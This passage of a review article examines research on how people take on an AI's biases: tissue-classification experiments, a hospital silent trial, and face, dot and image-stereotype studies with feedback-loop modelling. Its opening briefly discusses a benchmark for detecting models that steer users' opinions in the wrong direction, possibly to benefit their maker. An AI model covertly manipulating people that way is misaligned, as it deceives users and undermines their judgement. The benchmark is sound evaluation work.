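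A deliberative poll also gets its legitimacy from features that a private chat lacks, such as vetted materials, rival experts and people who disagree. The unchanged gap between the parties suggests that these features affect the outcome. And a match could reflect a shared slant, because the experts who write the briefing materials choose what to include. If they and the models lean the same way, the lean will count as a success on the benchmark.

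A mismatch is also ambiguous, because a model might draw on research published after a 2019 poll and so move people in a better direction than the poll did. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration partly because the relevant facts had changed too much.

The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding suspicious cases than for ruling out a problem with a model. A correlation across 65 proposals can hold even if a model pushes hard in the wrong direction on two or three of them. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large divergences one by one and are most concerned about any that would benefit the company that makes the model.

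## Do people keep making an AI's errors after it is gone?

People will disagree about whether a conversation that shifts someone's view of feminism misled or informed that person. The psychologists Vicente and Matute avoided this problem in 2023 by using a task with clear right answers. In two of their experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI still made its typical mistake when they later worked alone, on 18% and 33% of the samples where it could occur, compared with 5% to 7% for people who hadn't used the AI.

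### The task

Like the trainee with the diagnostic software, participants looked for samples with more dark cells than light ones, which counted as positive for an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. Each sample was a picture of 2,500 randomly placed "cells", some dark pink and some light yellow. The colours had the opposite meaning for half of the participants, so a general preference for answering "positive" can't explain the results. Before starting, everyone practised and had to classify at least five of six samples correctly.

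In the basic version, participants then classified 60 samples, ten at each of six ratios of dark to light cells from 80/20 to 20/80. The AI group also saw labels with the same flaw as the trainee's software, wrong for all ten 40/60 samples and right for the other 50. The researchers had chosen these labels in advance, without using a real AI. In the first experiment, none of the first ten samples were 40/60, so the AI group saw at least ten correct labels before the first wrong one.

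A 40/60 sample, with 1,500 light cells and 1,000 dark ones, is harder to judge than a 20/80 sample, but people without the AI got about 94% of the 40/60 samples right. So anyone who looked at the sample as well as the label could usually see that the label was wrong.

### Three experiments and two replications

The first experiment tested only whether people would follow the AI's wrong labels while they were on the screen. Among 169 psychology students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.2 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.7 for those without it (*d* = 0.59).

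The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, also tested whether people kept making the AI's errors without it. After the first 60 samples, everyone classified 25 more without the AI. In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Half started with the AI and half started alone, and the screen told them whether the AI was on. The AI still mislabelled ten 40/60 samples, which now made up a quarter of those it labelled.

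Two later experiments used nearly the same task. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, gave it to 86 first- and third-year medical students, who might be expected to take a diagnosis more seriously. The last experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reversed the AI's mistake, so it mislabelled samples with 60% dark cells. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI always got wrong. The figures for the 2026 experiment leave out people who used the AI after reading a warning about its errors.

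| Experiment | AI group, with the AI | AI group, later alone | Comparison group, first phase | Comparison group, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 6% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% | 37% (now with the AI) |
| Vicente and colleagues | 35% | 26% | 1% | 1% |
| *Warning people about the risk of AI error* | 35% | 24% | 4% | 6% |

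In all four experiments, people kept making the AI's errors after it was gone. In Experiment 2, the AI group's error rate was 29 percentage points higher than the comparison group's while they used the AI and 13 points higher afterwards, so a little under half of the extra errors remained. In the other experiments, roughly 60% to 90% remained. Experiment 3 had no group that worked alone throughout, so the best comparison is with the people who started alone. They may have been less tired when working alone, because that part came earlier in the session, but tiredness is unlikely to matter much because the comparison group in Experiment 2 did not get worse over time.

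People probably differed widely around these averages. When the AI group in Experiment 2 worked alone, its average error rate was 18% with a standard deviation of 31 points, which is close to the largest possible for that average. This suggests that most people made few or none of these errors, while a minority made them on most of the 40/60 samples.

Vicente and Matute had expected that practising alone first would protect people from the AI's errors, but in Experiment 3 it didn't. People who started alone got 93% of the 40/60 samples right, but once the AI's labels appeared, they misclassified 37% of them, as many as people who'd had the AI from the start. Lack of skill can't explain why they followed the wrong labels, because they had just shown that they could do the task. The experiment ended after they had used the AI, so it didn't test whether practice would have kept them from repeating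 the AI's mistake later on their own.

### Samples with no right answer

In the phase without the AI, Vicente and Matute also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The rule doesn't cover these 50/50 samples, and the AI had never labelled one. If people had learned to classify borderline samples as the AI did, they should put the 50/50 samples in the category it had wrongly used for the 40/60 samples.

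In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI did this for 2.91 of the five samples on average, compared with 2.15 for those who hadn't (*d* = 0.37). Guessing would give 2.5, so part of the difference came from the comparison group doing this less often than chance. The result was clearer in Experiment 3, where the average was 3.72 samples after using the AI and 2.65 before (*d* = 0.61). Among the medical students, the shares were 76% and 39%.

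Vicente and Matute call this a generalisation of the AI's bias. It is less troubling than the errors on 40/60 samples, because neither classification of a 50/50 sample is wrong, and people may reasonably use the AI's earlier labels to break the tie. But it shows that people had learned something from those labels that they could apply to new cases.

### Noticing the mistakes

Many participants knew that the AI made mistakes. At the end of Experiment 2, 58% of the people who had used it said they had noticed errors in its recommendations, as did 80.7% of all participants in Experiment 3. The people who noticed nothing could account for all the copying in Experiment 2, since they were 42% of the group and the error rate with the AI was 35%. They can't account for all of it in Experiment 3, where the average error rate with the AI was 37%. Even if the 19.3% who noticed nothing had misclassified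 every 40/60 sample while using the AI, the others must have misclassified at least 22% of them, which is three times the error rate of people working alone.

Perhaps these people realised that the AI was sometimes wrong without working out when. In the 2026 experiment, participants who had used the AI without a warning and said they had noticed errors estimated that 19% of its recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 17%. Knowing how often a system is wrong doesn't help much in judging a particular sample. Some people may also have said they noticed errors because they were asked directly, after finishing the task, whether they had detected any.

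In the first two experiments, but not in Experiment 3, people who made more of the AI's errors also rated it as more helpful and more accurate. They may have followed the AI because they trusted it. But they gave the ratings afterwards, so they may instead have wanted to think well of an AI they had already relied on.

### Slow recovery or a new rule

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for why the errors continued. People may stop examining the samples carefully while the AI is labelling them, and need time to get back into the habit. Or they may have learned a new rule from the labels. In the first case the errors should soon disappear, but in the second they could last until something corrects them.

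Vicente and Matute favour learning as the explanation, partly because they found no significant drop in errors when people in Experiment 3 went from working with the AI to working alone. This is weak evidence, because a non-significant drop can still be real, and this one probably was. Its p-value was 0.085, above the usual limit of 0.05, but only after a correction for multiple comparisons. Without the correction, it would have been about 0.005. Errors also fell by about half in Experiment 2, which suggests that many of the errors people made with the AI were simple compliance.

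If people only needed time to start checking again after the switch, they should have made fewer errors the longer they worked alone. In Experiment 3, they did not do significantly better on the last five 40/60 samples than on the first five, but five samples are too few to detect a slow improvement.

The best evidence for learning is which samples people got wrong. When people in Experiment 2 worked alone after using the AI, they misclassified 18% of the samples with 40% dark cells (40/60) but only 2% of those with 60% (60/40). People who were guessing because they weren't looking carefully should get both wrong about equally often. Inattention also wouldn't lead them to prefer one answer for the 50/50 samples.

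The new rule may have been simple. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which uses the medical students' results as an example, points out that the AI's systematic error amounts to a shifted threshold. Participants had learned to call a sample positive if more than 50% of its cells were dark. All of the AI's labels, including the wrong ones, fit a cutoff somewhere between 30% and 40%. A person who adopted this lower cutoff would misclassify the 40/60 samples and would also call the 50/50 samples positive, even though the AI had never labelled a 50/50 sample.

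A lower cutoff should also cause a few errors on samples with 30% dark cells, because they are now close to it. In Experiment 3, people who had used the AI later misclassified 5% of these samples, although the AI had always labelled them correctly. People who had not yet used the AI misclassified almost none. The difference is small, and Vicente and Matute didn't analyse it.

Vicente and colleagues report that medical students who had used the AI later made slightly fewer errors than the comparison group on the samples it had labelled correctly (about 0% compared with 2%). They interpret this as a small lasting gain in skill. But a lower cutoff makes it easier to get the 60/40 samples right, so some of the gain may come from the same change that made the students worse at the 40/60 ones.

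Learning is therefore the better explanation for most of the errors that remained, although the experiments can't show whether people learned from the AI's labels or from their own answers. Someone who had called several 40/60 samples positive may have kept doing so to be consistent. An experiment could separate the two by having some people watch the AI label samples without classifying any themselves.

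### What the experiments leave open

Vicente and Matute's experiments don't test their claim that biased recommendations can influence people "in the long term". People started working alone as soon as they had finished with the AI. The whole session took about 13 minutes on average in the 2026 replication, which had the same number of samples as Experiment 2. Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a longer break. Without them, nobody knows whether people would still make the AI's errors the next day.

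After the practice samples, participants also never found out whether their answers were right. Those who suspected that the AI knew something they didn't had no way to check, and one or two corrections might have brought them back to the original rule. Doctors do get some feedback, for example when a biopsy confirms or contradicts a diagnosis. But they may never hear about a patient they wrongly sent home, and the experiments are closer to that situation.

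Lindsay Syndrome is fictitious, so none of the participants, including the medical students, had any knowledge or experience to check the AI's labels against. Their mistakes also couldn't harm a patient. Both facts probably made it easier for the AI to influence the participants.

Vicente and colleagues argue that the effect could be worse in real diagnosis, because the task is more complex and an AI's mistakes are harder to spot. It is plausible that people would follow wrong advice more often while using the AI, but less clear that they would repeat its mistakes more often after it is gone. The simulated AI's mistake was unusually easy to learn because it depended on a single visible feature and fitted a simple rule. If a real system fails only for an odd combination of age, scanner and tissue type, its users may follow the wrong advice without learning the pattern.

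### A nurse and a model on trial

A case from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto suggests that an AI can also change real medical decisions without giving advice. Kwong and colleagues reported it in *NEJM AI* in 2024. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes it as a change in a group of clinicians, but the figures in the hospital's account, *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, are for one nurse practitioner, Mandy Rickard.

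Rickard runs a clinic for children with hydronephrosis, a kidney condition that can involve a blocked urinary tract. She examines ultrasound images for signs of a blockage that needs surgery, and sends some children for a nuclear scan, which is more invasive. She also oversees an AI model that makes predictions from the same kind of image. The hospital was testing the model in a silent trial, in which a model runs on current patients but plays no part in their care. *The silent trial* reports that in the first stage, from August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the predictions and kept them from the clinical team.

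Over time, Rickard found she could predict how the model would classify an ultrasound. The share of children with hydronephrosis whom she sent for nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. SickKids attributes the change to her repeated exposure to the model and says nothing else in her practice changed.

Kwong and colleagues call this "induced belief revision" and distinguish two forms. In the model-induced form, clinicians see a model's inputs and outputs so often that they begin to anticipate its predictions for new patients. In the data-induced form, they develop an intuition from collecting and labelling the data. Only the first is learning from an AI, and the two would be hard to separate in a clinician who had both seen the model's outputs and worked on the data.

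The case is much weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments, because it involves one person and no comparison group. Three more years of reading ultrasounds could also make a nurse more confident about skipping a scan. It also does not show that an AI's errors persist, because the hospital regards the change as an improvement and the model was still in use for research. Whether it was an improvement depends on whether any child who missed a scan had a blockage that needed treatment.

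Unlike the experiments, it involves real patients and covers a period of years. Compliance is also an unlikely explanation, because the model wasn't there to advise anyone. Rickard's team suggests limiting clinicians' exposure to a model under test, especially where one person provides most of the care. Otherwise, when a hospital compares the model's predictions with its clinicians' decisions, the two may agree partly because the clinicians have learned from the model.

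## How does a small bias grow when people work with an AI?

A hospital might train its next model on decisions by clinicians who have learned from the current one. Any error they had picked up would enter the new model, which could pass it on to more people. In such a feedback loop, human bias enters an AI's training data, the AI enlarges it, and people learn the enlarged bias from the AI. Glickman and Sharot tested most of this loop in experiments with 1,401 people. They trained an AI on judgements with a bias of 3 percentage points, and it ended up with a bias of 15 points. People who worked with it became more biased too. They didn't train a second AI on the judgements of people influenced by the first, so they didn't test the step in the hospital example.

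### Judging faces

In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces. Each array appeared for half a second, and participants said whether its faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending a sad and a happy expression of the same person in 50 steps, so they knew the right answer for every array. Half the arrays were more sad, so the bias is the share of "more sad" answers minus 50%.

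People answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 3 percentage points. The share fell from 56.7% in the first quarter of the session to 51.9% after that, so people seem to have largely corrected themselves.

The researchers used all 5,000 answers to train a convolutional neural network, an AI system that learns to classify images from labelled examples. They then gave it 300 new arrays, half of which were more sad. The network classified 65.3% of the arrays as more sad, a bias of about 15 percentage points.

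Fifty new participants judged 150 arrays alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged another 300 in six blocks, and could change each answer after seeing the network's. Before seeing the network's answer, they chose "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block and 61.4% in the last. The average across the six blocks was 56.3%, so the AI-induced bias was 6.4 points (*d* = 0.84).

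These participants had no bias on average before they used the AI. The bias came from the first 50 people and reached the new participants through the network. It therefore grew along the chain, rather than through an AI worsening a bias that one person already had. The network had also learned from the first group's early answers, which were more biased, so it passed on a mistake those people had mostly stopped making.

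### Why the network enlarged the bias

People are inconsistent when they judge faces in half a second, and the first group was right only 63% of the time. Suppose 53 out of 100 people would call a nearly balanced array "more sad". A network trained to match people's answers as often as possible would turn that slight lean into a fixed answer, because always answering "more sad" matches them 53% of the time. Giving that answer at random 53% of the time would match them only 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 50.2% of the time.

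This happens only when the faces are poor predictors of what people will answer. If nearly everyone agrees about an array, the network is most accurate when it relies on the faces. Noisier labels should therefore produce a larger bias, and Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on four sets of labels.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels (points) | Network's accuracy | Network's bias (points) |
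|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct answers, with 3% switched to add bias | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers, 53% of them "more sad" | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

With clean labels, the network reproduced the 3-point bias without enlarging it. With random labels, it called every array "more sad". The enlargement therefore comes from predicting inconsistent answers, not from training on biased data alone. It also depends on the network choosing one answer. A network that reported "53% likely to be more sad" could have passed on the bias at its original size.

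The network was slightly more accurate than the people it had learned from (66% compared with 63%), even though it was much more biased. The figures imply that it recognised about 81% of the more sad arrays (66% for people) but only 51% of the more happy ones (60% for people). Someone who compared their overall accuracy would have good reason to defer to the network, and would pick up its bias by doing so.

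Language models may enlarge biases too. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that studies typically find stronger biases in the models' outputs than in their training data or in the people who produced that data. The face experiment doesn't show that noisy labels cause this.

### The same chain with people only

To test whether people would also increase the bias, the researchers replaced the network with 50 people. Each saw 100 arrays with answers from the first group, then judged ten new arrays alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the first group, a difference that could be due to chance.

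Another 50 people then worked with these answers, just as others had worked with the network's. Their first answers were "more sad" 50.6% of the time at baseline and 51.5% while they saw other people's answers, and this share did not clearly grow over the session.

The amount of training data probably doesn't explain the difference. The network had learned from 5,000 examples and each person from only 100, but Glickman and Sharot found the same pattern when they trained people and the network on identical data. People also didn't enlarge the bias when the researchers paid them to predict other participants' answers, which is closer to what a network does.

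The last step of the comparison is less even, because one group worked with a single network that had a bias of 15 points and the other with a mixture of answers from 50 people whose bias was about 5 points. The second group had less bias to learn, so the human chain alone can't show whether people learn more readily from an AI than from an equally biased person.

### What the AI answered and what people believed

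Two further groups of 50 help with this question. One saw the network's answers but believed that they came from another participant. The other saw people's answers but believed that they came from an AI. (Glickman and Sharot's paper describes this last group incorrectly in one sentence, but its methods section and figure are clear.)

| Actual source | Source participants believed in | Switched after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers (points) |
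|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 6.4 |
| Network | Person | 17% | 3.9 |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 |
| People | Person | 11% | 0.9 (could be chance) |

In a separate test without any partner, people changed about 4% of their answers, so all four groups were responding to what they saw.

How often people switched depended mostly on whether they thought the answers came from an AI. About a third switched when they thought an AI disagreed with them, whether or not the answers came from one. This resembles the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which people relied more on an estimate if they thought an algorithm had made it.

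The rise in bias in people's first answers depended on both the actual source of the answers they saw and the source they believed those answers came from, but more clearly on the actual source. The network's answers produced a larger rise than people's answers overall, while the effect of believing the source was an AI emerged only as the session went on. People who saw human answers labelled as AI switched almost as often as those who saw the real AI's answers, but their own judgements changed less than half as much. How often people switch is therefore a poor measure of how much bias they are learning.

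A mild bias can still spread when people think it comes from an AI. One group saw human answers but thought an AI had given them. By the last block, this group answered "more sad" 54.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the people whose answers they had seen. Some of that match may be chance, since each group had only 50 people.

### Moving dots

The next experiment used a bias that the researchers built in themselves, as Vicente and Matute did. In each trial, 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage moved from left to right. They did 30 trials alone and then 30 with each of three algorithms, in varying order:

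- The accurate algorithm always gave the correct percentage.
- The biased algorithm was too high by up to 49 points, and by 25 on average.
- The noisy algorithm was also off by about 25 points on average, but in either direction.

Participants first gave their own estimate, then decided how much weight the algorithm's answer should have in a joint answer, and only then saw the algorithm's answer. Any change in their own estimates therefore had to come from earlier trials, as with the first answers in the face experiment. Bias here is the average of the participant's estimate minus the true percentage, and error is the average distance between the two in either direction.

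| | Bias (points) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.3 | 13.5 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.7 | 14.7 |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.2 | 14.4 |

Only the biased algorithm clearly made people more biased. The noisy algorithm was just as wrong on average, but its errors didn't consistently lean one way, so people had no bias to learn from it.

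The biased algorithm added 2.0 points, or 8% of its own 25-point bias. When another 50 people used it for five blocks, their bias averaged 5.0 points and grew by about one point per block. That average is a fifth of the algorithm's bias, whereas people in the face experiment took on more than 40% of the network's. This comparison is rough because the two scales differ. The share may have been smaller here because a 25-point error was large enough for many people to discount.

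The accurate algorithm reduced people's error by about 1.5 points, and by 3.6 points among 50 people who used it for five blocks. In both cases, people seem to have treated the algorithm's answers as corrections to their own. The same kind of learning that spreads an AI's bias can therefore also make people better at a task.

People's average error was no higher with the biased algorithm than when they worked alone, even though their estimates had shifted to one side. An employer who checked only the size of their errors would have missed the shift.

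### Did people notice the influence?

After the dots task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced their answers. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about 1.1 points higher than the biased one's. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had influenced people equally, and conclude that people were unaware of how strongly the biased one had affected them.

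The claim of equal influence is shaky. It compares a change in bias with a change in accuracy, which the researchers converted to a common scale in two ways. First, they divided each change by its starting value, but the starting bias averaged only 0.6 points, so even a tiny change can look very large. Second, they measured how far each algorithm's effect on a person stood out from the effects of the other two, which can hide how large the effects were. Neither method found a significant difference, but that doesn't show that the effects were the same.

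A simpler reason to think people underestimated the biased algorithm's influence is that their ratings of it didn't clearly differ from their ratings of the noisy algorithm's influence, although only the biased one had shifted their estimates in one direction. Participants may have rated each algorithm by recalling how much weight they had chosen to give it. A gradual change in how the dots looked to them would be much harder to notice than that deliberate choice. Most people in the autocomplete experiments also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

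### Pictures of financial managers

The tasks with faces and dots had right answers, but many worries about AI bias concern social stereotypes. In their third experiment, Glickman and Sharot generated headshots of a financial manager with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used AI system that makes images from text. Of the 100 images they used, 85 showed White men, but only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men of any race.

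One hundred people took part. In each of 100 trials, they saw photographs of six people: a White, an Asian and a Black man, and a White, an Asian and a Black woman. They chose the one they thought most likely to be a financial manager. Half of the participants then looked at the AI's images, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, for about two and a half minutes in total. The other half, the control group, looked at fractals, which are abstract patterns. Everyone then repeated the task.

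| | Chose the White man before | Chose the White man after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's images | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Saw fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

The two changes differ by 7.0 points (*d* = 0.46), with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 13. The researchers report the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

The change in the percentages is easier to interpret than the percentages themselves. Participants were asked who was most likely to have the job, so someone who thought one group was only slightly larger than the others could reasonably choose it every time. The control group shows that the change wasn't caused simply by repeating the task, but people who had just seen dozens of White men labelled as financial managers might have guessed what the researchers expected. A test some days later, with the question hidden among others, would be more convincing.

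Stable Diffusion 2.1 is an old model, but newer ones may have similar problems. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examines gender stereotypes across several generations of image models, using 8,000 images of 20 occupations.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) independently tested whether AI advice can raise stereotyping above people's starting level. In four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that fitted their first impression. They judged 24 faces alone and 24 with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The study measured bias as how much more "male" the chosen traits were for men than for women, according to earlier ratings of each trait.

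Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotypical. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes had a weaker influence, but they still removed and even reversed the original bias. Both effects also appeared when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 turned the traits into short character descriptions, and the descriptions made the recommendations against stereotypes more persuasive.

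The findings of Allan and colleagues therefore support the idea that an AI can enlarge a bias people already have, which the face experiment couldn't show directly. But participants chose the traits with the advice in front of them, so the result is evidence that they followed the advice, not that they learned from it.

### One round or a loop

Glickman and Sharot describe a "snowball effect", in which small errors grow into much larger ones. Their face experiment tested three steps: people's bias entered the training data, the network amplified it, and new people learned it from the network. The snowball effect also needs a fourth step, in which those people's answers train the next AI.

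The bias keeps growing only if the AI enlarges it by more than people dilute it. In rough numbers, the network multiplied the original bias by about 5, and people took on about 0.4 of the network's bias. One round therefore doubled the human bias (5 × 0.4 = 2), from 3 points to about 6. If both numbers stayed the same, a second round would bring it to about 12. With clean labels, the network multiplies the bias by 1, and the same people would bring it down from 3 points to 1.2.

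Neither number is likely to stay fixed. People who have learned from an AI may answer more consistently, which would make the next network's training data less noisy, so that network might enlarge the bias less. People might also correct themselves when they work alone, as the first participants did. Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether the bias lasts, although Vicente and Matute found that people repeated an AI's errors at least for the rest of a short session. Most real training data would also come from people who had never used that AI.

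Some later work treats the loop as established. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* describes a "vicious loop" in which biased outputs shape human decisions and the results become part of the next model's training data. Each step is plausible, but even if every step can happen, we would still have to measure a bias over several rounds to know how it changes.

*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) studied retraining without the human step. The researchers trained a model on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2018 to 2023. The model then wrote new reviews, which they mixed with the conference's 2024 reviews in different proportions to train its successor. This isolates the effect of learning directly from an AI's judgements. People may have written some of the conference's own reviews with AI help, which would be closer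 to the missing human step, but the researchers couldn't tell how many.

*LLM Biases* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of repeated training. In each round, some people decide for themselves and others leave the choice to the previous AI. The next AI is trained on both sets of decisions. The people who decide for themselves always draw on the same original distribution of choices, so the model assumes that using an AI never changes anyone's own judgement, whereas the face experiment found that it does.

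Repeated rounds can introduce a new bias instead of strengthening the original one. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), one AI generated images from text, another described the images, and the descriptions went back to the first. Over the rounds, the people in the images often came to look younger and more female, though this varied with the dataset and the subject.

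People may also slow a feedback loop down. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which participants revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of humans and AIs balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks.

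People sometimes behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes a study with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants who thought their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though it cost them money, because they wanted to teach it fairness. But many people don't know that their words or choices end up in training data, so they can't try to set a better example.

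### Signs of the loop outside the laboratory

AI seems to influence people on a large scale, at least in their vocabulary. Communications of the ACM reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of talks and other recordings from before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, speakers used more words that are typical of chatbots, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Recordings like these can become training data for later models. Using "delve" more often is harmless, though, and people may adopt a word more easily than a mistaken belief.

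Forecasts allow a closer check because they turn out to be right or wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of language models and human forecasters across categories of question. Before ChatGPT appeared, the two error patterns were very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits the first link of the loop, since the models had learned from the same public sources as the forecasters and shared their biases.

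After ChatGPT's release, the correlation between the patterns fell to −0.28. It should have stayed about the same or risen if forecasters had started to take over the models' biases. The questions asked in that period may have been different, so this doesn't prove that the models had no influence. Forecasters also eventually learn what happened, which gives them a chance to correct an error before it reaches the next model's training data.

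## How quickly do people take over an AI's bias, and why?

A feedback loop can spread a bias only as fast as people learn it. In the experiments with tissue samples, faces, moving dots and pictures of financial managers, people's own judgements moved towards the AI's error within a single session.

### Four tasks side by side

Each task measures bias in its own units, so the last column of the table puts the results on a common scale. It divides the shift in people's judgements by the distance between their starting point and the AI's position. A score of 0% means people ignored the AI, and 100% means they became as biased as it was. For the tissue samples, the starting point is the error rate of people who hadn't used the AI.

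| Task | Trials with the AI | Biased examples | Shift (points) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, Experiment 2 | 60 | 10 wrong labels | 13 | 14% |
| Tissue samples, Experiment 3 | 40 | 10 wrong labels | 26 | 28% |
| Faces, first block | 50 | About 12 arrays wrongly called "more sad" | 0.8 | 5% |
| Faces, sixth block | 300 | About 74 arrays wrongly called "more sad" | 11.5 | 75% |
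| Dots, one block | 30 | 30 estimates, on average 25 points too high | 2.0 | 8% |
| Dots, fifth block | 150 | 150 estimates, on average 25 points too high | About 7 | About 28% |
| Pictures of managers | 100 | 300 pictures, about 255 of White men | 7.0 | 13% |

Some of these figures are estimates. The counts for the faces are calculated from the network's accuracy and bias, which imply that it also wrongly called about 28 arrays "more happy". Glickman and Sharot report an average bias of 5.0 points over the five blocks of dots and a rise of about one point per block, and the figure for the fifth block assumes that this rise was steady.

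People needed the fewest biased examples in the tissue task, probably because the AI's mistakes were regular. Ten wrong labels on the same kind of sample amount to a rule, while the network's mistakes in the faces task were spread over similar-looking arrays, and some were in the opposite direction. But people in the faces task ended up closest to the AI's bias. The tasks can't be ranked more strictly because the researchers measured the shift while people were still working with the AI in the faces and dots tasks, but afterwards in the tissue and picture tasks.

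Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that GPT-4's recommendations shifted people's judgments within 20 trials. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time, and a control group worked alone. The recommendations had no clear effect on how well people told real themes from false ones, but they lowered the amount of evidence people wanted before saying yes. The researchers measured these two effects separately, whereas an accuracy score combines them.

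For example, suppose someone working alone accepts 50% of the real themes and 16% of the false ones. After the largest shift in the study, which occurred when the recommendation came with an explanation, this person would accept 63% of the real themes and 25% of the false ones. If half of the themes are real, accuracy would barely change (from 67% to 69%), but the person would accept many more false themes. In two of the three groups with recommendations, people required even less evidence to accept a theme in the last ten trials than in the first ten. The control group's standard did not change.

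### Following the AI and learning from it

People can follow an AI from the start, but their own judgement changes more slowly. In the faces experiment, Glickman and Sharot found no significant change from block to block in how often people switched after a disagreement. But the initial answers of people who worked with the network hardly moved in the first block, and the shift built up over the next five.

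In the tissue experiments, people could see the AI's label as they judged each sample, so we can't tell whether they had learned its bias or were only complying with the label. Learning became visible only after the labels were removed, so nobody knows whether people formed the new rule after two wrong labels or ten. A short test without the AI after every few wrong labels would show this. Some of the shift that Benk and Miller found may also be compliance, since people could see the recommendation when they made their judgements.

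### A simple learning model

A small calculation helps to show what these speeds imply. It is an illustration based on a few published averages, not a tested theory. Suppose that each trial moves a person's bias *b* a fixed fraction *a* of the way towards the AI's bias *B*:

b(next) = b + a(B − b)

The remaining gap then shrinks by the same percentage on every trial. After *n* trials, a person who started at b(0) has the bias

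b(n) = B − (B − b(0)) × (1 − a)ⁿ

In the faces task, people initially answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time and the network 65.3%, a gap of 15.4 percentage points. In the last block people were at 61.4%, which left 3.9 points, or about a quarter of the gap. If each trial closes the same fraction *a* of the remaining gap, and we take the middle of that block, trial 275, then (1 − *a*)²⁷⁵ = 0.25 and *a* ≈ 0.005, or half a percent per trial. At that rate, the first trial would move a person by less than 0.1 points, but half of the gap would be gone after about 140 trials.

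The value of *a* comes from the last block, so the model has to match that block, and the other blocks are a better test. The model predicts 51.6% for the first block and 57.3% for the average of all six, while the real figures were 50.7% and 56.3%. With only 50 participants, both differences could be due to chance. But the shape of the curve also differs. The model predicts the fastest learning at the start, with a rise of 3 points between the first two blocks and only 1 point between the last two. People's bias rose by roughly 2 points per block throughout. Perhaps they spent the first block working out whether the AI was worth listening to.

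The model fits the dots task less well. With the same *a* of 0.005, it predicts an average bias of 1.7 points after one block of 30 trials, close to the 2.0 that Glickman and Sharot measured in their main experiment. But for people who used the biased algorithm for five blocks, it predicts a rise to 12 points in the last block, and they reached only about 7, far below the algorithm's bias of 25.

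One possibility is that people also drift back towards their own unbiased judgement. In the faces task, they did this without any help. Before the AI appeared, the group that later used it answered "more sad" 52.2% of the time in its first block and 49.2% in the next four. The model can include this drift as a second fraction, *c*:

b(next) = b + a(B − b) − c × b

The person's bias now stops growing when the two forces are equal, at aB/(a + c), which is below the AI's bias. With *a* = 0.006 and *c* = 0.016, it levels off at 6.8 points in the dots task, and the block averages rise from 1.8 to 6.5. This is much closer to what people did, although a model with two adjustable numbers will fit a few averages more easily than a model with one.

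Under this version, but not the first, the learned bias should halve in about 43 trials once the algorithm is gone. The main dots experiment offers weak evidence that it did fade. Each participant used the three algorithms in one of three orders, and in two of those orders the noisy algorithm came straight after the biased one. Yet people's average bias with the noisy algorithm was only 1.2 points, not clearly above the 0.6 they had started with. The noisy algorithm's answers were right on average, which may have reduced people's bias. The researchers had also told participants that each block would use a different algorithm, which may have encouraged them to start afresh.

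Glickman and Sharot used their own computational learning model for the dots task, and report that it supports their view that people learned to be biased rather than merely adopting the AI's judgement. In the simple model, too, the change builds up in people's own judgements, but the model doesn't specify what they learn. They might start to see more rightward motion, or they might see the same motion as before and add a few points because the AI's numbers are usually higher.

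### Consistent answers or a trusted source

In *AI-induced hyper-learning in humans*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) argue that people may learn faster from AI than from one another. One reason they give is that an AI's answers contain a clear signal and little noise. Another is that people think AI knows more than they do in some fields. They also mention AI's ability to write persuasive arguments, but the AI in these tasks gave none.

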